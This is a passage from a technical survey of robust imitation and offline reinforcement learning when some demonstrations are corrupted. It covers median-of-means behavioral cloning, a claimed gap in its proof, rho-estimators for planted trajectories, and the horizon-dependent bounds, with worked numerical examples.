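If only a quarter of the demonstrations are good, no method can guarantee the right policy, but it may be able to return a short list that contains it. Charikar and colleagues study this approach, called list-decodable learning, for data in which a share α is good and the rest is arbitrary. Bad data that resemble the good data can shift the answer only slightly, and bad data that differ a lot form separate groups. A candidate belongs on the list only if it accounts for at least a share α of the data. With α = ¼, at most four candidates can meet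 this requirement if no two account for the same demonstration.

Candidates can overlap, however, and this makes accurate lists much longer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, worked out how much longer for the problem of finding the center of a normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With a list of about 1/α candidates, the best one may still be off by the order of √log(1/α). For the best candidate to lie within a distance r of the truth, the list needs about

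exp(C · log²(1/α) / r²)

candidates for some constant C, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do better except in the constant. Halving r multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 100 candidates becomes a list of 100 million. On the other hand, the length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The theorem is about averages, so for policies it is only a rough guide.

A small trusted reference set can pick the right candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m verified data points to be enough to choose among m candidates. For a list of length 1/α, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) puts the number at roughly log(1/α). Higher accuracy again requires more trusted points. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the number must be on the order of the logarithm of the list length, divided by r².

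If the candidates are deterministic policies, one trusted demonstration rules out every candidate that contradicts it. Two candidates that behave differently only in snow are harder to tell apart. If it snows in 1% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing snow requires about 300 trusted demonstrations, but choosing the wrong candidate affects only that 1% of runs.

The conversion also works the other way. Suppose five good demonstrations are enough to learn the task, but nobody knows which ones are good. If a quarter of the data is good, a random group of five is entirely good about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 draws. Training one policy on each of a few thousand random groups therefore gives a list of policies that very probably contains a good one. Other methods use a reference set to train a discriminator that scores every untrusted demonstration.

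### Learning from logged rewards is harder

Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but these include the reward at each step, and the recorded behavior need not be good. The learner looks for the best policy that the data support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this setting in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where an adversary can replace single records. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, they prove that a gap of order dHε to the best policy is unavoidable.

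The factor d arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on the rarest combination of situation and action. Suppose there are ten situations and twenty steering angles, so there are d = 200 combinations. At least one combination must make up at most 0.5% of the data, or 500 of 100,000 records. With ε = 0.1%, the adversary can change the recorded reward from 0 to 1 in 100 of those 500 records, which raises the average for that combination by 0.2. If the combination then appears 0.1 better than the best alternative, the learner can't tell whether it is really 0.1 better or 0.1 worse. A wrong guess can reduce the reward by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, or by 10 in total.

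This bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and hasn't seen the dataset, and even if the learner decides which data to collect. Zhang and colleagues point out that robustness is therefore impossible in the worst case once d reaches about 1/ε.

Later work confirms that the dependence on d is the right order for linear problems and looks for assumptions that weaken it. In Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, the adversary acts during data collection, so each change affects the rest of the run. In the linear case, the error their method incurs from corruption is proportional to d, which matches the known lower bound.

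*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features matter and lets the adversary rewrite whole trajectories. Its bound grows with √(sε), compared with √(dε) for a comparable earlier bound, a twentyfold improvement when 25 of 10,000 features matter. The new bound relies on an estimator that is too slow for most uses. With a faster estimator, √ε becomes the fourth root of ε, which is 0.32 instead of 0.1 at ε = 1%.

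Zhang and colleagues left open whether imitation could avoid the factor d. For deterministic experts it can, at least with unlimited computing time, because the policy that reproduces the most demonstrations has a regret of at most about 2εH whatever d is. Liu and colleagues contrast their guarantee, in which the tolerable ε doesn't depend on the dimension, with Zhang and colleagues' result. In logged-reward data, the best action may be one that hardly anyone tried, and the best policy might use it at every step. But in imitation the clean data come from the expert, so a situation that is rare in the data is also rare in the expert's runs.

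Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on learners that don't know ε. Suppose ten of 1,000 logged trips took a shortcut, and all ten arrived on time. The other 990 took the usual route, and half were late. Either the shortcut always works, or it never works and an adversary with ε = 1% changed all ten results. A learner that finds the best route whenever the logs are clean has to take the shortcut. If the logs are corrupted, its chance of arriving on time is 50 percentage points lower than on the usual route.

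No method can do well in both cases without information about which one holds. The problem disappears if the data cover every action well enough, and Zhang and colleagues give a method for such data that doesn't require the value of ε.

This limit doesn't apply to imitating a deterministic expert either. An imitator ignores the ten shortcut trips because 99% of the drivers went the other way, and the policy that reproduces the most demonstrations doesn't depend on ε. Particular methods may still need an estimate of ε. Liu and colleagues' method, for example, needs one to set its batch size.

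## Behavioral cloning with a median-of-means objective

Behavioral cloning minimizes an average of log losses, and a single extreme loss can shift an average by any amount. Liu and colleagues keep the log loss but replace the average with the median of means, which a minority of bad state-action pairs can shift only a little. They call the method Robust Behavior Cloning and describe its guarantee as the first for offline imitation learning when a constant fraction of the data is arbitrarily bad.

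### A median of averages

Suppose an engineer measures a car's braking distance fifteen times and gets an average of 10 meters. A logging fault then turns one reading, a 6, into 1,000, and the average jumps to 76.3. To compute the median of means, the engineer splits the readings at random into batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. Here are five batches of three:

| Batch | Readings | Average |
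|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 11, 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8, 12, 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 10, 7, 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 12, 9, 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 8, 10, 1,000 | 339.3 |

The median of the five averages is 11. Before the fault, batch 5 had an average of 8 and the median was 10, so the fault moved the estimate by one meter instead of 66. A reading of a million would have had the same effect as a reading of 1,000.

A second wild reading, in batch 1, would move the estimate to 12, which is still the average of a clean batch. A third, in batch 2, would ruin the estimate because three of the five batch averages would then be wild. As long as bad readings affect fewer than half the batches, the median lies within the range of the clean averages. Each bad reading can spoil at most one batch, so having more than twice as many batches as bad readings is enough.

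The median of the fifteen individual readings would tolerate even more bad ones, but a median estimates the average well only if the data are roughly symmetric, and log losses are highly skewed. Suppose a driver takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and a policy matches these probabilities exactly. Its loss is 0.01 on most pairs and 4.61 on the rest. The average loss is 0.056, while the median is 0.01 and is unaffected by the loss on the less common action. Averages of large batches are distributed more symmetrically than single losses, so their median is closer to the true average.

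### Extreme values in honest data

Researchers in optimization and computer science introduced the median of means in the 1980s, and much of the later interest in it concerns heavy-tailed data. In such data, extreme values are genuine but common enough to make the ordinary average unreliable. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare the two estimates for n independent observations with standard deviation σ. If we know only that σ is finite, the ordinary average has an error of at most

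σ / √(nδ)

with probability 1 − δ, and this guarantee is essentially the best possible for it. The median of means with about 8 · log(1/δ) batches has an error of at most

σ · √(32 · log(1/δ) / n)

For a failure probability of one in a million, the error bound is 1,000 · σ/√n for the ordinary average and 21 · σ/√n for median-of-means. For a failure probability of one in ten, the ordinary average has the smaller bound, 3.2 · σ/√n compared with 8.6 · σ/√n.

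The proof uses the fact that each batch average lies within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean with probability at least ¾. The median can be further off only if at least half of the batch averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8) with k batches. The argument extends easily to corruption, because a corrupted batch can be counted as one whose average is too far off.

When the data are clean and well behaved, median-of-means is less precise than the ordinary average. With a moderate number of batches, the variance of its estimate approaches π/2 times that of the ordinary average, so it takes about 57% more data to reach the same precision.

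### How corruption limits the batch size

In the running example, 1% corruption means 1,000 bad pairs out of 100,000. If each could spoil a different batch, the learner needs more than 2,000 batches, which leaves fewer than 50 pairs in each. The average of 50 values typically differs from the true mean by 0.14σ. More data doesn't help, because the number of bad pairs grows with it and the batches have to stay small.

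An adversary can exploit this spread. Suppose huge values spoil a random quarter of the batches. The median stays within the range of the clean batch averages, but it moves from their middle to about their 67th percentile.

Under adversarial replacement, as de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved, the error of the median of means is at most a constant times

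σ · (√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε)

The √ε term doesn't shrink with more data. It is 0.1 at 1% corruption, and no other estimator achieves a better order if we know only that the variance is finite. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, smaller batches reduce this term to the order of ε. For some asymmetric distributions, even ones where extreme values are very rare, no batch size reduces it below the order of ε^(2/3), although the trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the extremes, does better.

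The theorem covers corruption up to 40%. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) showed earlier that the method can handle up to 50% outliers, with worse constants. According to de Juan and Mazuelas, however, that result applies to a milder kind of contamination and doesn't describe the error that remains as the dataset grows.

### Comparing policies instead of scoring them

Picking the policy with the lowest median batch loss can favor a policy that does worse on most batches. Suppose policy A has losses of 3, 6 and 8 on three batches, and policy B has losses of 4, 9 and 5 on the same batches. B has the lower median, 5 against 6, but A has the lower loss on two of the three batches and the lower average, 5.67 against 6. The ranking reverses because A's median comes from the second batch and B's from the third, so the two medians don't compare the policies on the same data.

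If we subtract the losses batch by batch, we get −1, −3 and +3. The median difference is −1, which correctly favors A. Subtracting also removes much of the noise, because a difficult batch raises both losses. With ordinary averages, we get the same result whether we subtract before or after averaging, but with medians the order matters. Minsker notes that this is why methods that minimize a robust score directly often learn at a slower rate.

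Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, turned such comparisons into a procedure for choosing a prediction function. Every pair of candidate functions is compared in a match, which a function wins if it has the lower squared error on more than half the batches. If two functions make nearly the same predictions, the result is mostly luck, so a "referee" step uses a separate third of the data to estimate how far apart they are and cancels the match if they are too close. Functions that never lose a match enter a final round, which uses the last third of the data to pick one with a low prediction error.

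With high probability, the best function in the class wins or draws all its matches, and any other function that does so is close to it. But a tournament among a million candidates requires about 500 billion matches, and for a neural network the number of candidates is effectively infinite.

Lecué and Lerasle (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning by Median-of-Means*, replaced the matches with a single optimization problem. For each candidate f, find the rival g that beats it by the largest median margin, and choose the f for which this margin is smallest:

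min over f, max over g, of medianⱼ (ℓⱼ(f) − ℓⱼ(g))

Here ℓⱼ(f) is the average loss of f on batch j. The best function has a small margin because no other function has a much lower loss on most batches. This version doesn't need a referee, and one can try to solve it with gradient steps.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"*, replied that the guarantee follows almost immediately from their earlier lemmas, which show that the comparisons are correct on 98% of the batches. Even if an adversary changed another 40% of the results, the median would stay in the right range. But they doubted that a gradient-type search would find a solution with the same guarantee in a reasonable time.

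### The objective of Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu and colleagues apply the min-max objective to policies. An adversary may have replaced any fraction ε of the N state-action pairs. The learner splits the pairs at random into M batches of size b, where b is at most 1/(3ε), and computes the average log loss of a policy on each batch:

ℓⱼ(π) = (1/b) · Σ −log π(a|s), summed over the pairs in batch j

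It then chooses

π̂ = argmin over π, max over π′, of medianⱼ (ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′))

where both π and its rival π′ come from the policy class Π.

In the earlier example of 99 good actions and one planted swerve, the good policy gave the good action a probability of 0.99, and the worse policy gave it 0.95. Suppose the 100 pairs are split into ten batches of ten. On each of the nine clean batches, the average loss is 0.010 for the good policy and 0.051 for the worse one, a difference of −0.041. On the batch with the swerve, the losses are 0.93 and 0.35, a difference of +0.58. The median difference is −0.041, so the median-of-means objective selects the good policy, whereas plain cloning selected the worse one.

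If the policy class is flexible enough, the best policy under this objective gives the good action a probability of 1. It has no loss on nine of the ten batches, and its infinite loss on the tenth doesn't affect the median. This policy never swerves, whereas the best fit under plain cloning swerved in 63% of runs.

The objective can also ignore genuine actions that are rare. Suppose the expert makes an emergency stop in 1% of all pairs and the learner uses batches of 33 to protect against 1% corruption. About 72% of the batches then contain no stop, so a policy that almost never stops has the lower loss on most of them, and the objective selects it. An action must occur in about 2% of pairs to appear in half the batches. If a whole situation is rarer than that, most batches contain no examples of it, and the objective can score every way of handling it equally.

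Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the data may be corrupted, but Robust Behavior Cloning can incur it even when every recording is clean.

### The training algorithm

Solving the min-max problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Liu and colleagues therefore use a heuristic:

1. Give the policy π and the rival π′ random starting parameters.
2. Split the whole dataset at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs.
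3. Compute the difference ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) for each batch.
4. Pick the batch with the median difference.
5. On that batch, take a gradient step that lowers the difference by changing π and one that raises it by changing π′.
6. Go back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return π.

The difference subtracts the rival's loss, so raising the difference means lowering that loss. Both policies therefore take ordinary cloning steps on the same batch, and the competition between them affects only which batch they train on. Choosing the median batch helps because a wildly wrong action tends to magnify the difference between the two policies' losses. This pushes corrupted batches toward the top or bottom of the ranking, so the median batch is more likely to be clean. If the two policies became identical, every difference would be zero and the choice of batch would be arbitrary.

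The fresh split in each round is important. Lecué and Lerasle found that similar algorithms for regression perform poorly with fixed batches, and that reshuffling keeps them from getting stuck at a bad local solution. Reshuffling also makes it possible to find suspicious data by counting how often each data point belongs to the median batch and inspecting the points with the lowest counts.

Finding the median batch requires computing the loss of both policies on the whole dataset in every round. To save time, Liu and colleagues train on several batches around the median instead of one. Even so, their method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as plain cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's performance. On the simulated hopping robot, for example, it took 368 seconds instead of 88.

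Minsker analyzes a smoother variant of this approach, in which all batches near the center contribute to the gradient and distant ones don't. If there are no outliers and both the number and size of the batches grow, this variant is asymptotically as accurate as ordinary maximum likelihood. But even the smoother objective isn't guaranteed to have a unique solution or the convex-concave shape that makes min-max problems tractable.

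### The two theorems

Both theorems concern the min-max objective, not the training heuristic as such. They assume that the policy class is finite and contains the clean expert π*. According to the first, with probability at least 1 − c·δ,

average of TV(π̂(·|s), π*(·|s))² ≤ C · (log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities of the learner and the expert in state s, and the average is over the states the expert visits. N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and c and C are constants. The term log(|Π|/δ)/N is the usual statistical error and shrinks as N grows.

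The last term, τ, is the value of the objective at the returned policy, i.e. the largest median margin by which any rival policy beats it. Liu and colleagues state that τ is the sum of a term of order 1/b and the remaining optimization error. At the largest allowed batch size, 1/b equals 3ε, so the first term is of order ε and doesn't shrink with more data.

The second theorem converts this distance into regret. Liu and colleagues state it for tasks with discounted rewards, and for a task with H steps, each worth at most one point, it becomes

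regret ≤ C · H² · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

The square root appears because the first theorem bounds a squared distance, and the factor H² comes from compounding errors.

In the running example, H² is 10,000. With a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, the statistical term is 18.4/100,000, or about 0.0002. With 1% corruption and all constants set to 1, τ is 0.01 and the bound is about 1,000 points. A run is worth at most 100 points, so this bound guarantees nothing. Even with clean data and τ = 0, the bound is 136 points, whereas Foster and colleagues' analysis of plain cloning gives 15 points.

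The table compares the bound's corruption term, H²√ε, with the regret that no method can avoid when an adversary rewrites pairs.

| ε | Bad pairs | Largest batch allowed | Unavoidable regret (points of 100) | H²√ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 3,333 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 333 | 10 | 316 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 33 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3 | 50 | 3,162 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1 | 50 | 4,472 |
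| 35% | 35,000 | none | 50 | – |

At corruption levels of 1% or more, no analysis could guarantee a loss below 50 points. At lower levels, much of the gap comes from the square root, since √ε is far larger than ε when ε is small.

The batch condition is also restrictive. At 10% corruption, a batch can contain at most three pairs. At 20% it can contain only one, so the method takes the median of individual loss differences without any averaging. Above one third, no batch size meets the condition, although the theorem is stated for any ε below one half.

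The condition ensures that at least two thirds of the batches are clean even if every bad pair lands in a different batch. The condition is cautious because the learner splits the data at random after the corruption, so the adversary can't control where the bad pairs go. With a random split, about 53% of six-pair batches would be clean at 10% corruption, and about 51% of three-pair batches would be clean at 20%. But with such slim majorities, the adversary could still shift the median a lot.

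### A gap in the proof

The proof of the first theorem contains an error. It applies a standard inequality to a single batch of b pairs, after scaling the batch's log-likelihood ratio by N/b to give it the weight of the whole dataset. A later step replaces E[exp(cX)] with (E[exp(X)])^c, where c = N/b, but these aren't generally equal. If exp(X) is 1 or 3 with equal probability and c = 2, the first expression is 5 and the second is 4. For c above 1, the first is always at least as large as the second, but the proof needs the opposite inequality.

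If we leave out the factor N/b, the same argument gives a statistical error of about 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/b, which has the batch size b in place of the theorem's dataset size N. At b = 33 this is 1.1, which is more than the largest possible squared total variation distance, 1.

The emergency stops show that the theorem itself fails as stated. Suppose all recordings are clean, but the learner allows for 1% corruption and uses batches of 33. The class contains two policies, A, which matches the expert and stops with probability 1% at each step, and B, which stops with probability 0.01%. B has the lower loss on about 72% of the batches, so the objective selects B, and τ is exactly zero because neither policy beats B. As N grows, the theorem's bound shrinks to zero, but the squared distance between B and the expert stays at about 0.0001. This distance is small, but over 100 steps the expert stops at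 least once in 63% of runs and B in only 1%.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the final value of the objective to certify the policy's quality. In this example the value is perfect even though the policy almost never makes emergency stops anymore.

The example doesn't rule out a bound with a separate term of order ε, since 0.0001 is well below 0.01, and such a bound seems plausible. Lecué and Lerasle prove one for regression with squared loss, where the excess error is proportional to the number of batches divided by the number of data points, or 1/b. But they assume that the clean data points are independent, and the pairs within a run aren't. Their theorem also requires at least eight times as many batches as outliers, and outliers can make up at most 1/768 of the data, or 0.13%.

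### Results on simulated robots

In practice the method did much better than one would expect from its theorems. Liu and colleagues tested it on four tasks in the PyBullet physics simulator: a hopping robot, a two-legged walker, a running "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each dataset had 60,000 pairs, with 0 to 20% of them corrupted, and they evaluated each trained policy in 20 trials.

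The experiments compared Robust Behavior Cloning with plain cloning on the same corrupted data, plain cloning on clean data, and Noisy BC, which weights each state-action pair using an earlier version of the policy. Plain cloning on corrupted data performed far worse than the expert. Robust Behavior Cloning performed close to the expert's level up to 20% corruption and matched or outperformed Noisy BC.

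In another test, corruption stayed at 15% while the dataset size varied from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Plain cloning did not reach the expert's level at any of these sizes. The robust version performed nearly as well as plain cloning did on clean data of the same size.

In these tests, Liu and colleagues picked state-action pairs at random and replaced their actions, which range from −1 to 1, with either one of the two extremes or a value drawn uniformly from the range. They trained the policies by minimizing squared error, which is equivalent to log loss if the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with fixed spread. With enough data, a policy trained this way learns the average recorded action in each state. If the replacements average zero, 20% corruption turns an intended action of 0.9 into 0.72, so the robot pushes too weakly in every state.

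This kind of corruption is relatively easy for a median-based method to handle, because the wrong actions are spread on both sides of the right one. An adversary could instead push them all in the same direction, in the situation where this does the most damage. The tasks are also a weak test of the dependence on the horizon. Cloning on clean data reached the expert's level with very few recordings, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that compounding errors may matter less in these environments.

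Their settings don't specify the batch size either. At 20% corruption, the theorems require batches of a single pair, so it is unclear whether the tested configuration met this requirement.

*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) provides separate evidence that the training heuristic works on ordinary prediction tasks. It used nearly the same procedure to train neural networks on corrupted data. With 25% of the labels shuffled in a five-class problem, the procedure's accuracy was 85.6%, against 73.2% for standard training. With clean labels, both reached 95.6%. In a regression task with 25% of the outputs corrupted, the error was about 2.5 times the method's clean-data error, while training with squared error gave an error about 122 times as large.

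These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Lederer tried several numbers of batches and reported the one with the lowest test error. Someone with only corrupted data couldn't choose the number this way. In the regression task, the options included a single batch, which is the same as ordinary training. Huang and Lederer tested only random corruption and left deliberate attacks to future work.

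An attack on the first action of each run, such as the choice between the two unmarked buttons, would be a much harder test of Robust Behavior Cloning. First actions make up only 1% of the pairs in the running example, so about 72% of 33-pair batches contain none. The exact objective therefore can't distinguish the right button from the wrong one, even with clean data. The heuristic might still learn the choice, because reshuffling sometimes puts a first action in the median batch. But if the adversary has swapped the button in every recording, the policy would then learn to press the wrong one.

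## Whole corrupted trajectories and long tasks

Robust Behavior Cloning scores batches of state-action pairs without using information about which trajectory each pair came from. This discards useful evidence when an attacker plants whole trajectories, because a planted trajectory often contains many bad actions. The unavoidable regret is also much lower in this case, at εH instead of εH². To get near that limit, a learner has to score each trajectory as a whole.

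### Contamination as misspecification

A policy class is misspecified if no policy in it could have produced the data. Planted trajectories have this effect even when the clean expert is one of the candidates, because the data then come from the Huber mixture P′ = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q, where P and Q are now the expert's and the attacker's distributions over runs. To see how far the clean expert is from this mixture, expand the square in the definition of squared Hellinger distance, which gives 2 − 2 · Σ √(P(x) · P′(x)). If no planted run could have come from the expert, P′(x) equals (1 − ε) · P(x) on every run the expert can produce. The sum is then √(1 − ε), and

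squared Hellinger distance = 2 · (1 − √(1 − ε)) ≈ ε

The squared distance is 0.01 at ε = 1% and 0.103 at ε = 10%. It is smaller when the planted runs overlap with the expert's. For example, if the expert takes each of two routes half the time and every planted run takes the left one, then at ε = 1% the left route's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the squared distance is 0.000025.

A method that tolerates a misspecified policy class should therefore tolerate planted trajectories too. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this tolerance by an approximation factor C:

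squared distance (learner, source) ≤ C · squared distance (best candidate, source) + statistical error

The source is the distribution that generated the data, and the statistical error vanishes as the dataset grows. The clean-expert guarantee of Foster and colleagues covers the case where the best candidate's distance is zero. With 1% planted trajectories, that distance is at most about 0.01, so the remaining error with unlimited data is at most about 0.01 · C. Squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once C reaches 200.

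### How far log loss can go wrong

For behavioral cloning with log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that C is of order H · log W, where W is the largest factor by which the source's probability for an action can exceed a candidate's. If every candidate gives every action a probability of at least 0.0001, W is at most 10,000, and H · log W is at most 921 for a 100-step task. At 1% corruption, the bound is then 9.2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

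The failure behind this number is real. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 demonstrations are clean and the other ten are planted runs in snow, each with 100 wrong actions. The policy class contains only two policies:

- The clean expert drives perfectly on ordinary roads and gives each planted action a probability of 0.0001. Its total loss is 10 · 100 · 9.21 = 9,210.
- The rival reproduces the planted runs exactly. On ordinary roads it gives the right first action a probability of only 0.0001 and afterwards drives like the expert. Its total loss is 990 · 9.21 = 9,118.

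Minimizing log loss selects the rival, which goes wrong in 99.99% of ordinary runs. A planted run can add up to H · log W to the clean expert's log loss, while the rival can spoil a clean run by getting a single step wrong, which adds log W to its own. Complete failure is therefore possible once ε exceeds 1/(H + 1), which is 0.99% for a 100-step task and 0.1% for a 1,000-step task.

C has no upper limit if policies can assign an action zero probability, as deterministic experts do, because a single planted action can then make the clean expert's loss infinite.

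### Comparing whole demonstrations with a bounded score

The ρ-estimator, which Baraud, Birgé and Sart (2014), in *A new method for estimation and model selection*, introduced, limits how much any one data point can count. Rohatgi and colleagues apply it to imitation. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the log loss of policy π summed over the whole of demonstration i. The score of π against a rival π′ on that demonstration is

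τᵢ(π, π′) = tanh((ℓᵢ(π) − ℓᵢ(π′)) / 4)

Rohatgi and colleagues write the same function using the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the demonstration, and the chances of moving from state to state again cancel out. Tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. If the losses differ by 0.1, the score is 0.025, about a quarter of the difference. If they differ by 9.21, it is 0.98, and if they differ by 921, it is 1.

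The learner then chooses

π̂ = argmin over π, max over π′, of Σᵢ τᵢ(π, π′)

Replacing τ with plain log-loss differences would give every candidate the same strongest rival and reduce the formula to behavioral cloning. Because τ is bounded, different candidates can have different strongest rivals, so the search over rivals is unavoidable.

In the snow example, the clean expert scores −0.98 against the rival on each of the 990 ordinary runs and +1 on each of the ten planted ones. The total is −960, so the expert wins easily. A planted run can add at most 1 to the total, however improbable its actions are. Even with the ten planted runs, a rival would have to take the right first action in more than 96% of ordinary runs to beat the expert.

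The score also works for the emergency stops, where the median-of-means objective failed. Over whole 100-step runs, the expert's average score against the policy that almost never stops is −0.43, so the ρ-estimator keeps the stops. The estimator also doesn't need an estimate of ε, because it has no batch size to set.

A deterministic policy either reproduces a demonstration in full or gives it zero probability. When all candidates are deterministic, each demonstration's score is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and the total is the number of demonstrations that π′ reproduces minus the number that π reproduces. The ρ-estimator then picks the policy that reproduces the most demonstrations. This is the rule that came within a factor of two of the unavoidable error, and the ρ-estimator extends it to stochastic policies.

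Rohatgi and colleagues proved that its factor C is a constant, whatever the length of the task. Their proof gives 68, so at 1% corruption the squared distance to the source is at most 0.68 plus the statistical error. This is a weak bound, but for a deterministic expert a short calculation does much better. Assume that there is enough data to ignore sampling error:

1. On a clean run the expert gives every recorded action probability 1, so no rival can beat it there, and its score is zero or below. On a planted run its score is at most 1. Its average score against any rival is therefore at most ε.
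2. The chosen policy does at least as well, so its average score against the expert is also at most ε. Planted runs can lower that average by at most ε, so the clean runs contribute at most 2ε.
3. If the chosen policy reproduces a clean run with probability w, that run contributes (1 − √w)/(1 + √w), which is at least (1 − w)/4.
4. The learner's chance of departing from the expert, the average of 1 − w, is therefore at most about 8ε.

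At ε = 1%, the learner departs from the expert in at most 8% of runs, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 1,000. On a 100-step task worth one point per step, it loses at most eight points on average, compared with the one point that no method can avoid losing.

The obstacle is computation. Comparing every pair among a million candidates on 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps takes on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, and a neural network has far more than a million possible parameter settings. The search can be easy for small problems. *Robust estimation of a regression function in exponential families* (2020) describes an algorithm that found ρ-estimators for regression models in a few iterations, including when the data contained outliers.

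A short list of candidate policies is also manageable for the ρ-estimator, and Rohatgi and colleagues use this to fix a weakness of log loss. Their factor of H · log W grows to H · log W/δ if the bound must hold with probability 1 − δ and the statistical error must stay small. They therefore split the data into parts (about eleven for δ = 1%) and train a policy with log loss on each of the first five or so. The ρ-estimator then uses the remaining parts to choose among these policies. This removes the division by δ but leaves the factor of H, and if planted runs have skewed all five policies in the same way, the ρ-estimator has no good policy to choose.

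### Fabricated runs and attackers who see the data

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that all demonstrations are independent and come from one policy acting in the same environment. Some planted data satisfy this assumption. Suppose a saboteur actually drove the bad runs, on the same roads and from the same starting points as the expert. The mixture then has the same distribution as data from a single driver who decides before each run whether to behave like the expert or the saboteur. If the state includes the run's history so far, this driver counts as a policy, and the theorems apply unchanged.

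Someone who edits files could also fabricate a recording that no policy in the environment could produce, such as one that shows the car on one street at step 40 and on another at step 41. For this case, Baraud and Birgé (2016) proved a stronger guarantee in *Rho-estimators revisited*. It applies to ρ-estimators and holds whatever distribution the data come from, with a constant of about 150. The observations must be independent but needn't share a distribution, so a fixed list of planted runs is allowed. The bound also doesn't depend on which probability densities one assigns to outcomes that are impossible under every candidate.

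The formula for τ amounts to one such assignment, so fabricated transitions don't break the guarantee. This conclusion is an inference, because neither paper discusses fabricated demonstrations. No similar argument works for the log-loss theorem, because its proof follows the run step by step and relies on the real environment to supply each next state.

Neither theorem covers adversarial replacement, because an adversary who reads the dataset before choosing what to overwrite violates independence. The four-step calculation still applies, but its limit rises from 8ε to 9ε because the adversary can also erase a share ε of the clean runs, and the learner may depart from the expert in all the erased runs.

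All these results treat a whole trajectory as either clean or bad, so they are of little use when an expert makes occasional mistakes in every trajectory. Sriraman and colleagues need different methods for that problem.

### Why adding up losses step by step costs a factor of H

An easier approach would be to keep the usual training procedure, which sums a loss over steps, and replace log loss with a more robust loss. This helps, but the benefit is limited.

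Suppose a dataset has 990 clean runs and ten planted ones, and there are 100 kinds of hazard. Hazard 1 always occurs at step 1, hazard 2 at step 2, and so on. Each clean run meets exactly one hazard, with the hazards spread evenly across the runs, while each planted run meets all 100 and handles every one wrongly. The dataset therefore contains about ten right responses and ten wrong ones for each hazard. If policies see only the current situation, any loss summed over steps is tied between the right and wrong responses at every hazard. The learner can only guess, and it goes wrong in about half of all runs, although only 1% of the trajectories were bad.

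Comparing policies on whole demonstrations breaks the tie. The clean expert reproduces 990 of them, while a policy that handles one hazard wrongly reproduces only about 980. That policy matches none of the planted runs, because each contains 99 other mistakes.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved a more general barrier. Their theorem covers any learner that chooses its rule for step h using only the expert's rules up to step h and its own earlier choices. The barrier holds even if the learner knows those rules exactly, so more data would not remove it. In their construction, the expert always performs the same sequence of H binary actions. For each step, a candidate policy has a guess at the whole sequence, and the policy goes wrong whenever the starting state matches one of its guesses. The best candidate guesses the correct sequence at every step, so it fails for only one starting state. A stepwise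 learner doesn't know the later actions yet and has to revise its guess about every second step. With H = 100, it makes about 50 different guesses and fails for about 50 starting states.

The construction has 2¹⁰⁰ starting states, so even 50 failures are a negligible share, and the adversary replaces only one trajectory in about 10³⁰. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a stronger construction as an open question. The hazards don't settle that question, because a stepwise learner could detect from the earlier part of each run that the wrong responses all come from runs full of mistakes. The snow example does, however, show the damage at 1% corruption for ordinary log loss.

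They also show that applying the bounded score separately at each step achieves a factor of order H. This requires no condition on W, so zero probabilities are no longer a problem. The search is still hard, because the objective isn't convex even for simple policy classes.

### Does another distance remove the problem?

In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue that the factor of H is an artifact of using Hellinger distance. They instead use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which a candidate's log loss exceeds the source's. Unlike squared Hellinger distance, KL divergence over a run is exactly the sum of the divergences at each step. With this measure and a bounded W, the factor for log loss is barely above 1. The statistical error does grow in proportion to H, but it shrinks with more data.

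This is a fair point for ordinary misspecification, but it helps much less with planted trajectories, because the constant factor multiplies a larger number. The KL divergence from the contaminated source to the clean expert includes the expert's log loss on every planted run. In the snow example this is about 0.01 · 921, or 9.2, while the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01. Xu and colleagues bound regret by the square root of half the divergence, which is 2.1 here when the total reward is at most 1. Log loss therefore has no useful guarantee at 1% corruption under either measure.

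### A better factor may be too expensive to compute

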